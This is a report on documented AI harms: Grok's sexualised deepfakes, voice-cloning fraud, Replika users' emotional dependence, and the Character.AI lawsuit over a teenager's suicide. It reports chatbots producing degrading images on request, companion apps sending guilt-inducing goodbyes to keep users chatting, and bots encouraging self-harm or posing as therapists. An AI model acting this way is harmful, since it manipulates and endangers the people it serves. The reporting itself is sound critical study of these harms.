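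After X announced its new limits, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues. In the first round, Grok made sexualised or degrading versions in most cases, even when the reporters warned that the person was vulnerable or would feel humiliated. It made fewer in a second round a few days later, but still a significant number. Benzinga reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical requests. The test was small, but the comparison shows that companies could build safeguards that worked against these requests. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on Grok's platform.

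### The company's defence

The company has consistently placed responsibility on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man it accused of using Grok to make CSAM, its first such case, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November it said that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tools, and that it reports offenders to the police.

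The people who typed the requests are to blame for them, but in the first wave they did not have to defeat a safeguard, as talk of bad actors finding ways to misuse a tool suggests. AI Forensics stresses that Grok responded to simple, direct requests, and calls this "foreseeable misuse". It also argues that a social network's usual defence, that it only hosts what others post, fits badly when the network's own chatbot makes the picture. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) places the episode in a years-long history of similar abuse on the platform.

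### Investigations, lawsuits and bans

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok ten days later, and California's attorney general began an inquiry on 14 January. By March, French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the deepfakes had broken Canadian law (The Canadian Press, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026).

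The two largest European cases remain undecided. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In October Ofcom moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. By then X had fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography, so Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was still open in early December.

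A survivor of child sexual abuse sued xAI in California, alleging that Grok had used real images of her abuse to generate new ones (OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026)). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law, much as San Francisco had sued nudification websites. Virginia alleges that Grok's published standing instructions told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage (Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026)). It also accuses X of misleading the public about its January restrictions, and seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation. The courts have not ruled on these claims.

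An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the ones that already applied to X. The United Kingdom has moved towards its own ban. Separately, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

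### Foreseen, but apparently not tested

After May 2025, nobody at xAI could reasonably have called this harm unforeseeable. The public evidence best fits the explanation that xAI knew of the harm but did not test for it, although testing would have been easy. Staff could have uploaded photographs of consenting colleagues and made the requests that 404 Media had already described, much as Reuters reporters later did. If someone at xAI did run such a test, the failure was the company's decision to launch the feature despite the warning. Virginia's attorney general comes close to alleging this when he describes the weak safeguards as "not a failure but a feature". X's internal documents might show whether xAI ran such a test, and the European Commission has ordered X to preserve those about Grok until the end of 2026.

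## Cloned voices and faces in fraud

A cloned voice can harm both the person it imitates and the person it deceives, and usually neither is a customer of the company that made the software. These victims are harder to count than the people in Grok's fake nudes, because a fraudulent phone call seldom leaves a recording. It is easy to show that people can misuse voice cloning, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much money criminals have stolen with it.

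### How software copies a voice

Voice-cloning software can generate speech in a particular person's voice, including words the person never said. Its developer trains a model on recordings of many speakers so that it learns how voices differ in pitch, accent and rhythm. When a user supplies a short sample of a new voice, one part of the model converts it to a list of numbers that describes those characteristics, and another part uses the list and the text to generate the speech. Some newer models skip the separate description. They treat the sample as the beginning of a recording and predict how it would continue if the same speaker read the new text. Software for faking video similarly learns a face from existing footage and shows it with new expressions and lip movements.

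Developers mostly test the quality of cloned speech. Volunteers rate how natural it sounds from one to five, and the average is the mean opinion score. A speaker-recognition program measures how closely the clone resembles the original voice, and a speech-recognition program transcribes the speech to check for garbled words. These tests suit a company that sells audiobook narration, but they don't measure the risk of fraud. If anything, higher scores mean a greater risk, because a convincing voice is useful to criminals too.

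A test for fraud would have to examine the service around the model. For example, testers could try to clone a stranger's voice without permission, then check whether the company could trace the clone to them. Filtering the text to be spoken is less promising, since "Mum, I've had an accident" could come from a fraudster or from a radio play.

### A warning in 2019

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss at the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), he had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The fraudsters rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to ask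 for another payment. By then the executive was suspicious and did not pay again, because the reimbursement had not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number.

Several officials told the newspaper that this was the first crime they had heard of in which criminals had clearly used AI, but the evidence was too weak to justify "clearly". The claim came from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, whose fraud expert Rüdiger Kirsch believed that the criminals had used commercial voice software. He had tried one such product on his own voice and thought the copy sounded real. The caller could therefore have used a cloned voice, but could also have been a good human mimic, and the police investigation ended without a suspect who could have said which.

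Whatever happened on that call, any company that launched a voice-cloning product in the following years could have read about this kind of fraud. Law enforcement authorities and AI experts had already predicted that criminals would use AI, and a security researcher told the newspaper that using voice-cloning software did not require a doctorate in mathematics.

### ElevenLabs' public beta

The start-up ElevenLabs announced the public beta of its speech software on 23 January 2023, according to Harrison Dupré in *Series of Un4Chanate Events*. The software could clone a voice from a clean recording a little over a minute long. The following Sunday, 4chan users shared clips of what sounded like celebrities making racist and violent remarks. In one, a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. Joseph Cox reported in Motherboard that a post containing many of the clips also linked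 to the ElevenLabs beta, which suggests but does not prove that the users made them with it.

On the Monday, ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", without naming any. The recognition time was therefore about a week, whether measured to the first press report or to the developer's acknowledgement, which is very short. This was partly because the abusers showed off their recordings on a message board, which someone using a cloned voice to defraud a pensioner wouldn't do.

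The 4chan clips showed that an anonymous user could copy a voice without the speaker's agreement. They were not fraud, but a fraudster needs little more than that ability. ElevenLabs said it could trace any clip to the user who made it, so The Verge was slightly unfair to write of "a complete lack of safeguards" in a report preserved by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of material on harms involving AI. But tracing only helps after a clip has been misused, and only if the account leads to a real person. Cox noted that users could sign up quickly and start generating voices.

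Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* (2023) reports that ElevenLabs was now considering stricter checks, listing payment details or identity documents, a recording of the speaker reading a set text, and manual approval of every request. The company could have adopted any of these before the launch, because none required knowledge that it could have gained only from the abuse.

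These checks would not all have been equally useful. Requiring payment, for instance, does little to keep criminals out when the price is low. In a survey of the market that spring, the security company Recorded Future (2023) found that many cloning platforms were free to anyone with an account and that the others rarely cost more than $5 a month. Requiring a recording of the speaker reading a set text is a stronger check because a fraudster can't simply find one on social media.

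### Calls from relatives in trouble

In the "grandparent scam", which is older than voice cloning, a caller pretends to be a relative who has been arrested or hurt and needs money at once. In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, warned that criminals could now make the scam more convincing by cloning the relative's voice from a short clip found online. GBH (2023) reported that the FTC advised people to hang up and call the relative back.

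In a much-repeated case, a mother in Arizona heard what sounded exactly like her daughter, crying that "bad men" had her. Winters (2025), in *Scamplified*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America, describes the voice as AI-generated. An anonymous poster questioned such stories on a forum, in *Are scammers using AI voice cloning to fake kidnappings?* The poster had found no evidence in the news reports except the parents' certainty about what they had heard, and doubted that criminals would go to the trouble of finding a particular child's voice when any recording of a terrified child might do.

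Without a recording, a family that gets a fraudulent call in a relative's voice has no way to find out whether the caller cloned the voice or imitated it. Phone lines and crying both distort a voice, and a parent who believes that a child is in danger does not calmly compare sounds. In 2021 Marilyn Crawford, a grandmother in Ontario, agreed to pay $9,000 to get her grandson out of jail even though the voice on the phone sounded slightly different from his, according to *Her grandson's voice said he was under arrest*. Her family later wondered whether fraudsters had cloned his voice. They may have used an imperfect clone, but it is equally possible that a stranger did a rough impression and she heard what she expected to hear.

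Victims may mistake an ordinary impersonation for a cloned voice if they have read about cloning, or a clone for a good actor if they have never heard of it. A criminal case does not always settle whether scammers used cloned voices. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 973*, a Montreal ring allegedly used them to take $21 million from grandparents in 46 American states between 2021 and 2024. The ring began work about a year and a half before ElevenLabs launched its beta. Even if it did use cloned voices, some of the money could have come from calls without them.

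Experiments suggest that a cloned voice could deceive a victim. Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes*, played real and artificial speech in English or Mandarin to 529 people, who spotted 73% of the fakes. Giving them examples beforehand helped only slightly. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), cited in *AI voice cloning scams*, asked listeners whether two recordings came from the same person, which is closer to the judgement a victim has to make. Listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They identified clones as artificial only about 60% of the time.

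These rates do not carry over directly to fraud. The volunteers knew they might hear a fake, and they listened without phone-line distortion or fear for a relative, so a real victim may be easier to fool. However, the volunteers were judging strangers' voices, and a grandmother knows her grandson's voice much better. An experiment in which researchers phoned people and imitated their relatives would be more informative but hard to justify ethically.

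### The Arup video call

The clearest case of synthetic media in a large fraud involved video. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, asking for a secret transaction. He then joined a video conference with what looked like the financial officer and other colleagues. The South China Morning Post reported that he made transfers to five bank accounts over a week. The 15 transfers totaled $25.6 million. Fortune (2024) reported that he had been suspicious at first but put his doubts aside.

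The police received a report of the fraud on 29 January, after the money had been sent, and described the case publicly the following Sunday without naming the company (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* quotes its statement: "We can confirm that fake voices and images were used."

The police think the fraudsters prepared the video in advance from public clips of the officer's face and voice, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024. The employee could not interact with the video. The fraudsters gave him instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext, and sent the rest of their orders by instant message.

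So the fake video was one step in a fraud that otherwise consisted of text messages and bank transfers. It still mattered, since the message alone had made the employee suspicious. The same government answer advises people to test a caller by asking them to turn their head or answer questions, which a recording could not do. This advice may not stay useful for long. Winters describes software that changes a person's face live on camera, which criminals have already used in romance scams.

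Police believed fraudsters used the same basic method in May 2024, when an employee of a Hong Kong trading company sent nearly HK$4 million after a video conference lasting almost half an hour with a fake boss. The government did not identify the software in either case, so it is impossible to tell whether a developer's safeguards failed or the software never had any.

### Developers that held their models back

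Some developers foresaw impersonation and limited access to their models because of it. In January 2023, the same month as the ElevenLabs beta, Microsoft researchers announced VALL-E, a voice model that could imitate a speaker from a three-second sample. They warned that people might use it to impersonate someone or deceive voice-identification systems, and Microsoft did not release it.

By late 2022, OpenAI had developed a similar model, Voice Engine, which needed a 15-second sample. When the company described it publicly in March 2024, it gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI watermarked the audio so that it could trace a clip to its source. It also urged banks to stop identifying customers by voice.

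A few months later, OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation and could therefore imitate the person talking to it. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that on rare occasions in testing, the model did this without being asked. Having identified the risk before release, OpenAI restricted the product to preset voices that it had created with actors, and added a separate program that stops a reply if the voice departs from the chosen one.

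Restricting access to voice-cloning models also restricts their beneficial uses. One Voice Engine partner used the model to give a young patient back something like her own voice after a brain tumour had damaged her speech, and others used it for translation and education. Restrictions also protect the public only to the extent that competitors adopt them. When Microsoft withheld VALL-E, a fraudster could still sign up for another company's service.

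A cloning service can also stay open to the public but check that the speaker agrees. In 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports examined how well six cloning products did this. Four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical means of confirming consent, and the testers could make a clone from publicly available audio. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had taken steps to make this harder. Winters quotes Grace Gedye, who wrote the assessment, as saying that there are "basic steps companies can take" but that some are not taking them.

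Six products are a small part of the market, and the test did not show that anyone had used them for fraud. But it did test the right thing, and a consumer group could afford to run it. The result is awkward for ElevenLabs, which two years earlier had itself suggested asking for a recording of the speaker reading a set text. Consent checks are also limited because, as Winters points out, people with enough technical skill can build their own unmoderated tools, which are much harder to track.

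### What the official figures count

People often use two large American figures to show how much voice cloning costs. Neither measures it.

The larger figure comes from the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to a committee of Congress, which put reported losses to impostor scams in 2025 at over $3.5 billion, from more than a million reports. An impostor scam is any fraud in which someone pretends to be somebody else, by any means. Many begin with a text message or an email, and according to the FTC (2026) some of the costliest start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. AARP, the American organisation for older people, notes that the FTC does not separate frauds that used AI from those that did not.

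The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It lists 22,364 "AI Related" complaints with losses of about $893 million, roughly 4% of all losses reported to the center that year. A complaint gets this label if it mentions artificial intelligence, whether or not anyone has confirmed that AI was used. Investment fraud accounted for about $632 million of the AI-related losses. In these schemes, criminals use AI to write thousands of different messages to potential victims, or to make videos in which a celebrity appears to recommend an investment. Some of those videos contain a cloned voice, but the FBI gives no separate figure for them.

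Its closest figure for cloned voices in phone calls is for "distress" scams, the family-emergency frauds described above. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to these scams, less than 1% of the $893 million. Some of those losses may not have involved a cloned voice, because the FBI describes how criminals use voice cloning in such scams but doesn't say they used it in every case.

Businesses reported losing about another $30 million to AI-related "business email compromise", in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. The total comes from 135 complaints, covers both AI-written emails and cloned voices, and is only about 1% of the losses the center recorded for this type of fraud. 2025 was the first year for which the bureau published losses to AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so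 the figures cannot show whether the problem is growing.

Secondary accounts often omit these distinctions. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Cause Major Financial Losses in the US*, an automatically generated summary of news coverage, says the FBI and the FTC reported "hundreds of millions" in losses to voice-cloning scams. The FBI's figures do not support that claim, and the FTC does not publish a figure for voice-cloning losses.

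### Is cloning a large part of fraud?

A sceptic can therefore argue that voice cloning has attracted far more attention than its known share of fraud justifies. Police figures from Hong Kong strengthen the argument. In 2024 a legislator asked about a study that had reportedly found a tenfold increase in deepfake scams within a year. The Hong Kong government replied that the police had received three deepfake fraud cases since they began counting in 2023. Later that year, the government's *LCQ21* again gave a total of three, for January to November 2024. The government recorded around 43,000 frauds of every kind in 2025 and slightly more in 2024, so known deepfakes made up less than one case in 10,000.

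Most cases may go unrecognised or unreported, as is usually argued in reply, but under-reporting affects ordinary fraud as well, so it is no reason to think that cloning accounts for a larger share. It does make the true losses larger. The FTC cites research in which fewer than 5% of the victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints.

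The FBI argues instead that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, because losses to investment fraud were over $8 billion and victims linked only $632 million of that to AI. That may be true, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, since the figures would be the same if most of those frauds had involved no AI.

The Hong Kong government recorded few deepfake cases, but it defined a deepfake as a falsified image, so its count may leave out phone calls that used only a cloned voice. The cases it did record involved very large sums, so losses can be high even if the crime is rare. One was the Arup case. In another, involving more than HK$360 million, a syndicate used deepfakes in online dating to sell false cryptocurrency investments.

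The technology has also improved quickly, and older figures may understate the present risk. David McClellan, who runs the anti-scam company Social Catfish, told AARP that his company had not seen "one decent AI scam" before 2024 but had then seen a huge surge in deepfakes. He has a commercial interest in public concern about scams, and he seems to have been thinking mainly of video. If he is right, though, some of the voice-cloning stories from 2021 to 2023 were probably about impostors who did not use AI.

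Criminals have used cloned voices and faces in some very costly frauds, but there is so far little evidence that cloning drives the billions lost to impostors. The case for consent checks does not depend on such evidence, because copying someone's voice without permission wrongs the speaker even if nobody loses money, and two of the six products that Consumer Reports examined had already made such copying harder.

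Voice-cloning companies could help measure the fraud. If ElevenLabs can trace any clip to the user who made it, as it said in 2023, it could compare its records with recordings of fraudulent calls held by police. A match would be far stronger evidence of cloning than a relative's memory of a voice. Finding no match would prove less, since the fraudster might have used another company's service or run an open-weight model on their own computer.

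## Replika and emotional dependence on a companion chatbot

A companion chatbot is one designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. It may harm its own customers, many of whom like it very much, whereas most victims of fake nudes and cloned voices were not customers of the tools used against them.

The San Francisco company Luka launched Replika, one of the best-known companion chatbots, in 2017. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had lost her best friend and fed his text messages into a chatbot so that she could keep talking to him, according to New York Magazine. Other people liked the prototype, and Kuyda set out to build something like the AI assistant that a lonely man falls in love with in the film *Her*.

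### What Luka sold

Luka marketed Replika as "The AI companion who cares". On its website and in the app stores, the company presented the app as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety, manage stress and look for love. Vice reported that some of Replika's advertisements portrayed users as lonely or unable to form connections, and implied that they could find sexual fulfilment by paying for erotic role-play or "spicy selfies".

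Several features encouraged users to become attached. Each user designed and named a single character, who was there at every visit. Luka stored details such as the user's interests and past topics so that each conversation would continue from the last. The character also seemed to have feelings about the user. A reviewer for UnHerd (2023) found that the chatbot updated a "diary" every night about how wonderful the reviewer was and how loved the chatbot felt.

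Basic conversation was free, but closer relationships required a subscription, which cost $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or $299.99 for life (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). Subscribers could make the character a partner or a spouse, and the description of the spouse option included the words "Exchange vows and roleplay married life". Roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika.

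*AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of users' complaints about Replika, describes sexual advances that users had not invited and affection that they took for a trick to sell the premium plan.

### The change of February 2023

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy (Garante privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, 2023). The order followed press tests in which Replika gave sexual replies to users who said they were minors. The Garante also argued that features meant to affect a person's mood could increase the risks to emotionally vulnerable people. It gave Luka 20 days to explain how it was addressing these problems.

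Within days, users in other countries noticed that their Replikas had, without warning from Luka, stopped responding to sexual or flirtatious messages. Some chatbots changed the subject, and others no longer seemed to remember the user. Kuyda wrote of new "safety measures and filters" without saying what they were, and the behaviour came and went for a few days, so users could not tell whether the change was permanent. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines.

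For *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, Tong (2023) interviewed Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had "married" his Replika, Lily Rose, in the app. He called her "a shell of her former self" and said the worst part was the isolation of being unable to tell the people around him that he was grieving. Another user said Luka had "lobotomized" his companion. A researcher quoted in Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* points out that the refusals were in stiff, corporate language, so users experienced a change in their companion's personality as well as the loss of a feature.

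Kuyda told Tong that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian order, and that Luka never meant users to become so involved. The first claim is hard to accept because at the end of March Luka listed its restrictions on sexual conversation among the steps it had taken in response to the Garante. The second is hard to accept because Luka sold a "spouse" setting and should have expected customers to use it. Replika's former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, said that Luka put more emphasis on sexual content once it saw that this increased subscriptions, but Kuyda disputed that Luka had lured users with promises of sex.

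On 24 March Luka relented and let anyone who had joined before 1 February switch back to the earlier version, Tong reported in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. New customers did not get the option. Kuyda acknowledged that the "abrupt change was incredibly hurtful" and promised a separate app for romance, developed with psychologists. Butterworth switched Lily Rose back at three in the morning and was delighted, but he had already begun to worry that the developers would let her become obsolete.

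The Italian case continued for two more years. In May 2025 the Garante announced a €5 million fine, and an appeal was pending. The breaches concerned Luka's legal basis for using personal data, its privacy policy and its lack of age checks. None concerned dependence, although the original order had mentioned the risk to vulnerable people. The Garante enforces data-protection rules, and a company could follow all of them and still sell a product that its customers come to depend on.

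### What users wrote before the change

Researchers had found signs of dependence before any of this happened. In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues studied 582 posts about mental health written on Replika's Reddit forum between 2017 and 2021. They used grounded theory, building their categories from a close reading of the posts instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance.

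*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises their main finding as "role-taking", in which users felt that Replika had needs and emotions of its own that they had a duty to look after. This is an unusual kind of dependence on a product, because these users would have felt guilty about deleting the app, as if they were abandoning someone.

Many of the posts praised the app for making people feel less alone. Others described Replika answering yes when users asked whether they should hurt or kill themselves, according to Scientific American. Luka later wrote that it had trained its models to respond more safely on such subjects.

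The study cannot show how common any of this was, because the researchers chose posts about mental health, and people who write on a forum about their chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users. De Freitas and colleagues add that troubled people may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, so distress among users does not prove that the app caused it.

### Measuring the loss

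De Freitas and colleagues tried to measure users' attachment to Replika and the effects of disrupting it. They asked 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit to rate their satisfaction, support and closeness in eight relationships. On all three measures, the users rated Replika above a close friend and below only a close family member.

In a second survey, 120 users rated from 1 to 100 how much they would mourn losing various things for good. The average was 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Kuyda helped post this survey in the company's online communities, so it will have reached the keenest users. The researchers accept that their samples are not typical of the public.

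The analysis of the change covered 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60, though many of the apparently joyful posts were ironic or nostalgic. No similar shift occurred in early 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so the season or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain it. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 to 63 of 9,721, a fivefold increase in their share.

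Sixty-three posts is still a small number, and 321 posts mentioned refunds. The sorting was also rough. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to be about serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned them, though 32 of those linked the problem to the change in Replika. Unhappy users may also have posted more than contented ones, and the researchers say the Reddit data cannot establish causation.

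In an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps, those who imagined an update after which their companion became cold and rejected them scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. The score fell to 39 when users had the option to restore the old version. In a similar experiment with 302 users, the mourning score was 40 when an upgrade improved the companion but it was also in love with 600 other people.

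*Alignment Is Not Enough* overstates the paper's result when it cites the fivefold increase as causal evidence of harm to mental health. The experiments show what causes people to expect to mourn, but they did not measure mental health. The Reddit posts describe real distress but can't prove its cause. Together with the interviews and the hotline links, though, they make it hard to doubt that the change hurt a number of people badly.

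It is less clear that all these people showed emotional reliance, because an attachment can be strong without displacing anything else in a person's life. People mourn pets, for example, and this is not usually seen as a reason not to have one. Butterworth's wife knew about Lily Rose and did not mind. The users' grief shows that they were strongly attached and that a company could damage its customers' wellbeing overnight by changing its software. Finding out how many of them had also given up friends or sleep for the app would have required asking them.

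### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user wants to leave, a point where the interests of the user and the company can diverge. The researchers tested six apps, including Replika. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

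| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 |
| Talkie | 114 |
| Replika | 62 |
| Character.ai | 53 |
| Chai | 27 |
| Flourish | 0 |

The paper's much-quoted figure of 37% falls to 31% when Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, is included. The farewells were scripted, although the abstract calls them "real", and the accounts or conversations were new, so the study does not show how a Replika responds to a long-term user. It also does not show that anyone at these companies wrote or wanted the chatbots' clinging replies. A model could learn this behaviour from romantic fiction or from the ratings of users who enjoy being missed. Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid it in either case.

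The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Those who received a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Replies that made the user feel guilty or pretended to grab the user's arm also kept people longer than the polite farewell did.

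Enjoyment did not explain any of this. Curiosity explained some of the extra time and messages when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. Anger led people to write more, often to tell the chatbot off, but did not explain why they stayed longer. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which a participant answered a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. One told Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

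### The case for companions

Many users say that Replika helped them, and there is no good reason to dismiss all of their accounts. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies in which users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts, and an experiment in which AI companions reduced loneliness. After the February change, users told PC Gamer that their simulated relationships had been lifelines. Without a chatbot, someone who is alone at night may have nobody to talk to. If the app has kept even a few people alive, that weighs heavily against the distress it has caused others.

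Users' accounts of being helped by Replika are limited evidence that it works. Its website displays stories from grateful customers, and people who felt worse and deleted the app are less likely to appear there or in a survey of its users. Someone who believes the app saved them may be right, but they can't know how they would have fared without it. Finding out requires comparing users with similar people who did not use a companion chatbot, ideally over weeks or months.

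Even if the benefits are real, users can still become dependent. One woman told Vice that Replika had helped with her depression until it said, without warning, that it had dreamed of raping her. The more someone relies on a companion to stay well, the more harm the company can do by changing it. This is at least as good a reason for companies to give notice of changes and keep old versions available as it is to oppose companion apps.

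### Why success and dependence looked alike

Before February 2023, Replika was thriving by the usual measures. Fortune (2022) reported about 7 million users and more than 180,000 positive reviews in Apple's App Store. Tong later reported company figures of 2 million total users and 250,000 paying subscribers. The two user totals evidently count different things.

Around 2018, Luka considered limiting romantic conversations, according to The Decoder, but decided against it after users said these conversations helped with loneliness and sadness. This was a reasonable response to the feedback, but someone who has become dependent on a companion chatbot will usually give the same feedback as someone who simply enjoys it.

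Luka also used people's ratings, with snippets of their conversations, to develop its model. In Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that imposed the fine, the company explains that users could mark a reply with reactions such as "love" or "meaningless" and rate a conversation "happy", "neutral" or "sad". It also had filters for phrases associated with self-harm, insults or murder. Luka mentioned no check for dependence, but the Garante had asked about data, not dependence.

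Emotional dependence is hard to detect from a chatbot's replies because it depends on the user's life outside the chat. A filter or a test of single replies could catch a chatbot that encourages suicide, because the words themselves are dangerous. It could also catch a manipulative goodbye, as the 2025 study did after only four exchanges. But "I missed you today" might please a married man who chats for ten minutes on the train, and might give someone else one more reason to cancel dinner with a friend. Even a grader who reads the whole conversation may not see the difference if the user never mentions the dinner.

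Usage figures don't separate these users either, since both open the app every day and renew their subscriptions. The difference appears when the companion goes away, and Luka's update was in effect a crude and painful test of that. Luka could have run a gentler test in any year since 2017 by asking its users how they would feel if their Replika ceased to exist. De Freitas and colleagues learned a good deal by asking 120 people that question. Luka could also have asked whether users were seeing less of their friends.

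An A/B test could have made matters worse. If Luka had tested clingy goodbyes, the Jessie experiment suggests that messages would have increased, and the company might have counted that as an improvement. A companion that encouraged people to go out and make friends would probably have lowered usage among the users it helped most.

Luka now says it has limited explicit romantic content and added warnings against emotional dependence, according to Desde Abajo's *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* (2026). If the warnings work, some of its most devoted customers will use the app less. Luka still advertises a companion who is "Always on your side", as Ellerton notes in *Are Chatbots Better Partners?* (2026).

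## Character.AI, its teenage users and the lawsuits

Replika gives each user one companion, built on a design Luka controls. Character.AI, a chatbot service that opened to the public in autumn 2022, lets users create their own characters and share them with everyone else.

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied Replika), had worked on a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left to start Character Technologies. This history comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The court took its facts from the complaint, which it had to treat as true at that stage.

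### Characters made by users

Users make the characters on Character.AI. They fill in a name, a description and a "definition" of what the character is like, and the company's language model plays the part. They can keep the character private or share it. Users can also write personas for themselves, which affect how characters treat them. Testing before release could not cover a character that somebody would invent a month later, or how it would respond to a particular user's persona.

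This excuse is weaker for Character Technologies than it would be for the developer of an open-weight model, because the company ran every character on its own service, kept the conversations and chose which characters to recommend. According to the complaint, the characters it recommended most often included supposed mental health professionals. If that is right, the company could have found a serious problem by testing the characters it recommended, without testing millions of others.

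Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over. It had a filter against pornographic replies, which some users campaigned to remove, but the complaint alleged that the app did not check ages and gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. The number of people who worked on safety at the launch is not public. In October 2024 the company wrote that it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy within the previous six months. Others may have done that work before, but these appointments came late for a service that had been open to 12-year-olds for well over a year.

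In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, the mother who brought the lawsuit quotes Shazeer as wanting to "let people use it however they want". She took the remark from a podcast and was arguing a case against him, but it does describe a general-purpose product. A developer who does not decide what a product is for will find it hard to list who it might harm.

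### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing services and later licensed its technology. She told the Senate that she was the first person in the United States to sue an AI company for wrongful death over a suicide.

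Garcia alleged that her son talked mostly to chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters, and that some of these conversations were romantic or sexual. One character asked him to stay faithful to it and not to encourage other women's interest. Another claimed to be a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he became withdrawn and quit his school basketball team, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. Garcia says that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human who could help. In his last conversation he spoke of coming "home" to the character, and it asked him to do so.

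The company said it cared deeply about its users' safety and aimed to provide a space that was "engaging and safe", according to a report carried by Middle Tennessee State University. In court it argued that the Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech, that the app was a service, not a product, and that it had no special relationship with Sewell that would create a legal duty to him.

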